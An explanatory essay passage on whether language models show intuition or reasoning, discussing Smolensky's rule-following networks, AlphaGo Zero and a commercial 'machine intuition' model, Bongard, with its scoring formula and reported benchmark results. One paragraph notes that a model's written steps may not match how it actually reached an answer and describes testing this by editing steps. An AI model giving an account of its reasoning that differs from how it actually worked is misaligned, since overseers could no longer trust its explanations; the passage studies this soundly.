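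A model that writes and checks a long solution no longer fits the description of a system that has intuition but cannot reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues' table still puts language models under intuition and conventional programming under reasoning, even in a version dated April 2026. Its description of intuition as fast, associative and unable to correct itself suits a single forward pass better than it suits such a model. Sun's paper, which came before most of these models, concludes that implicit processes are enough to explain language models' limited ability to handle symbols, and that developers would have to add explicit reasoning to reach human-level intelligence. A narrower claim is that each forward pass resembles intuition, because it turns the text so far into a judgement about what to write next without any written steps explaining that judgement.

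Smolensky's 1987 paper outlines how a network might follow rules given to it in words, such as "if this condition holds, do that". The network stores each rule as a pattern of activity. When a condition holds, the pattern for that condition brings back the rest of the rule. The network then interprets the rule as if an instructor had just said it, and carries out the action. This creates a new situation, which brings back another rule. The same network provides both the intuition and the rule-following, because following a rule in words depends on understanding language.

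With practice, the learning procedure builds direct connections from the situation to the action. As these connections develop, the network skips some rules but still needs others. Eventually the connections produce the action before the slower process can retrieve the first rule. Smolensky meant this as a theory of how people become experts, but something similar happens when AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict the results of its own search. A judgement that once required many steps can later take a single pass, so the same task may be intuitive for one network and not for another.

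The written steps can also mislead, because a model may reach its answer in a way the text doesn't mention, as happened when the model explained its addition. To test whether a model depends on its written reasoning, researchers can change a step in the text, instead of an activation vector, and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

### A product sold as machine intuition

Some companies now sell models designed to make judgements without writing anything. In a September 2026 report, Ding and colleagues at AgentBull, one of these companies, describe its model Bongard as an example of "machine intuition". They define this as the ability to learn relationships within situations and use them to form direct judgements. Another company, TypeSafe AI, had already named such products "System One models", after Kahneman's System 1.

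A user gives Bongard some evidence, a question and a list of possible answers. The model computes a vector hᵢ for each answer and a vector g for the question as a whole. It then scores each answer by

zᵢ = w · hᵢ + (A hᵢ) · (B g) / 16

where training sets the list of weights w and the tables A and B, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The first term depends on the answer's vector alone, and the second measures how well it matches the question's. Because Bongard produces no text, it can respond quickly. AgentBull reports a median of 36 milliseconds for short requests.

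The company also reports that Bongard got 78 per cent of 23,900 decisions right on the DecisionBench benchmark, ranking fourth among 61 systems. An extra stage of training raised its accuracy on reworded questions from 75.7 to 85.9 per cent, though these questions test only a mild departure from familiar conditions. A further stage, in which it learned from the results of actions in simulated environments, raised its accuracy on another set of tests from 50.6 to 64.8 per cent. This last result is relevant to learning from feedback.

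These are a company's claims about its own product's speed and accuracy, and they don't show that Bongard makes judgements the way people do. Ding and colleagues mention the chess networks and Othello-GPT as related examples, but evidence about those networks doesn't apply to a model with a different design and training. An ordinary spam filter also returns a probability without explaining it, so an unexplained probability isn't enough to distinguish intuition from other kinds of classification.
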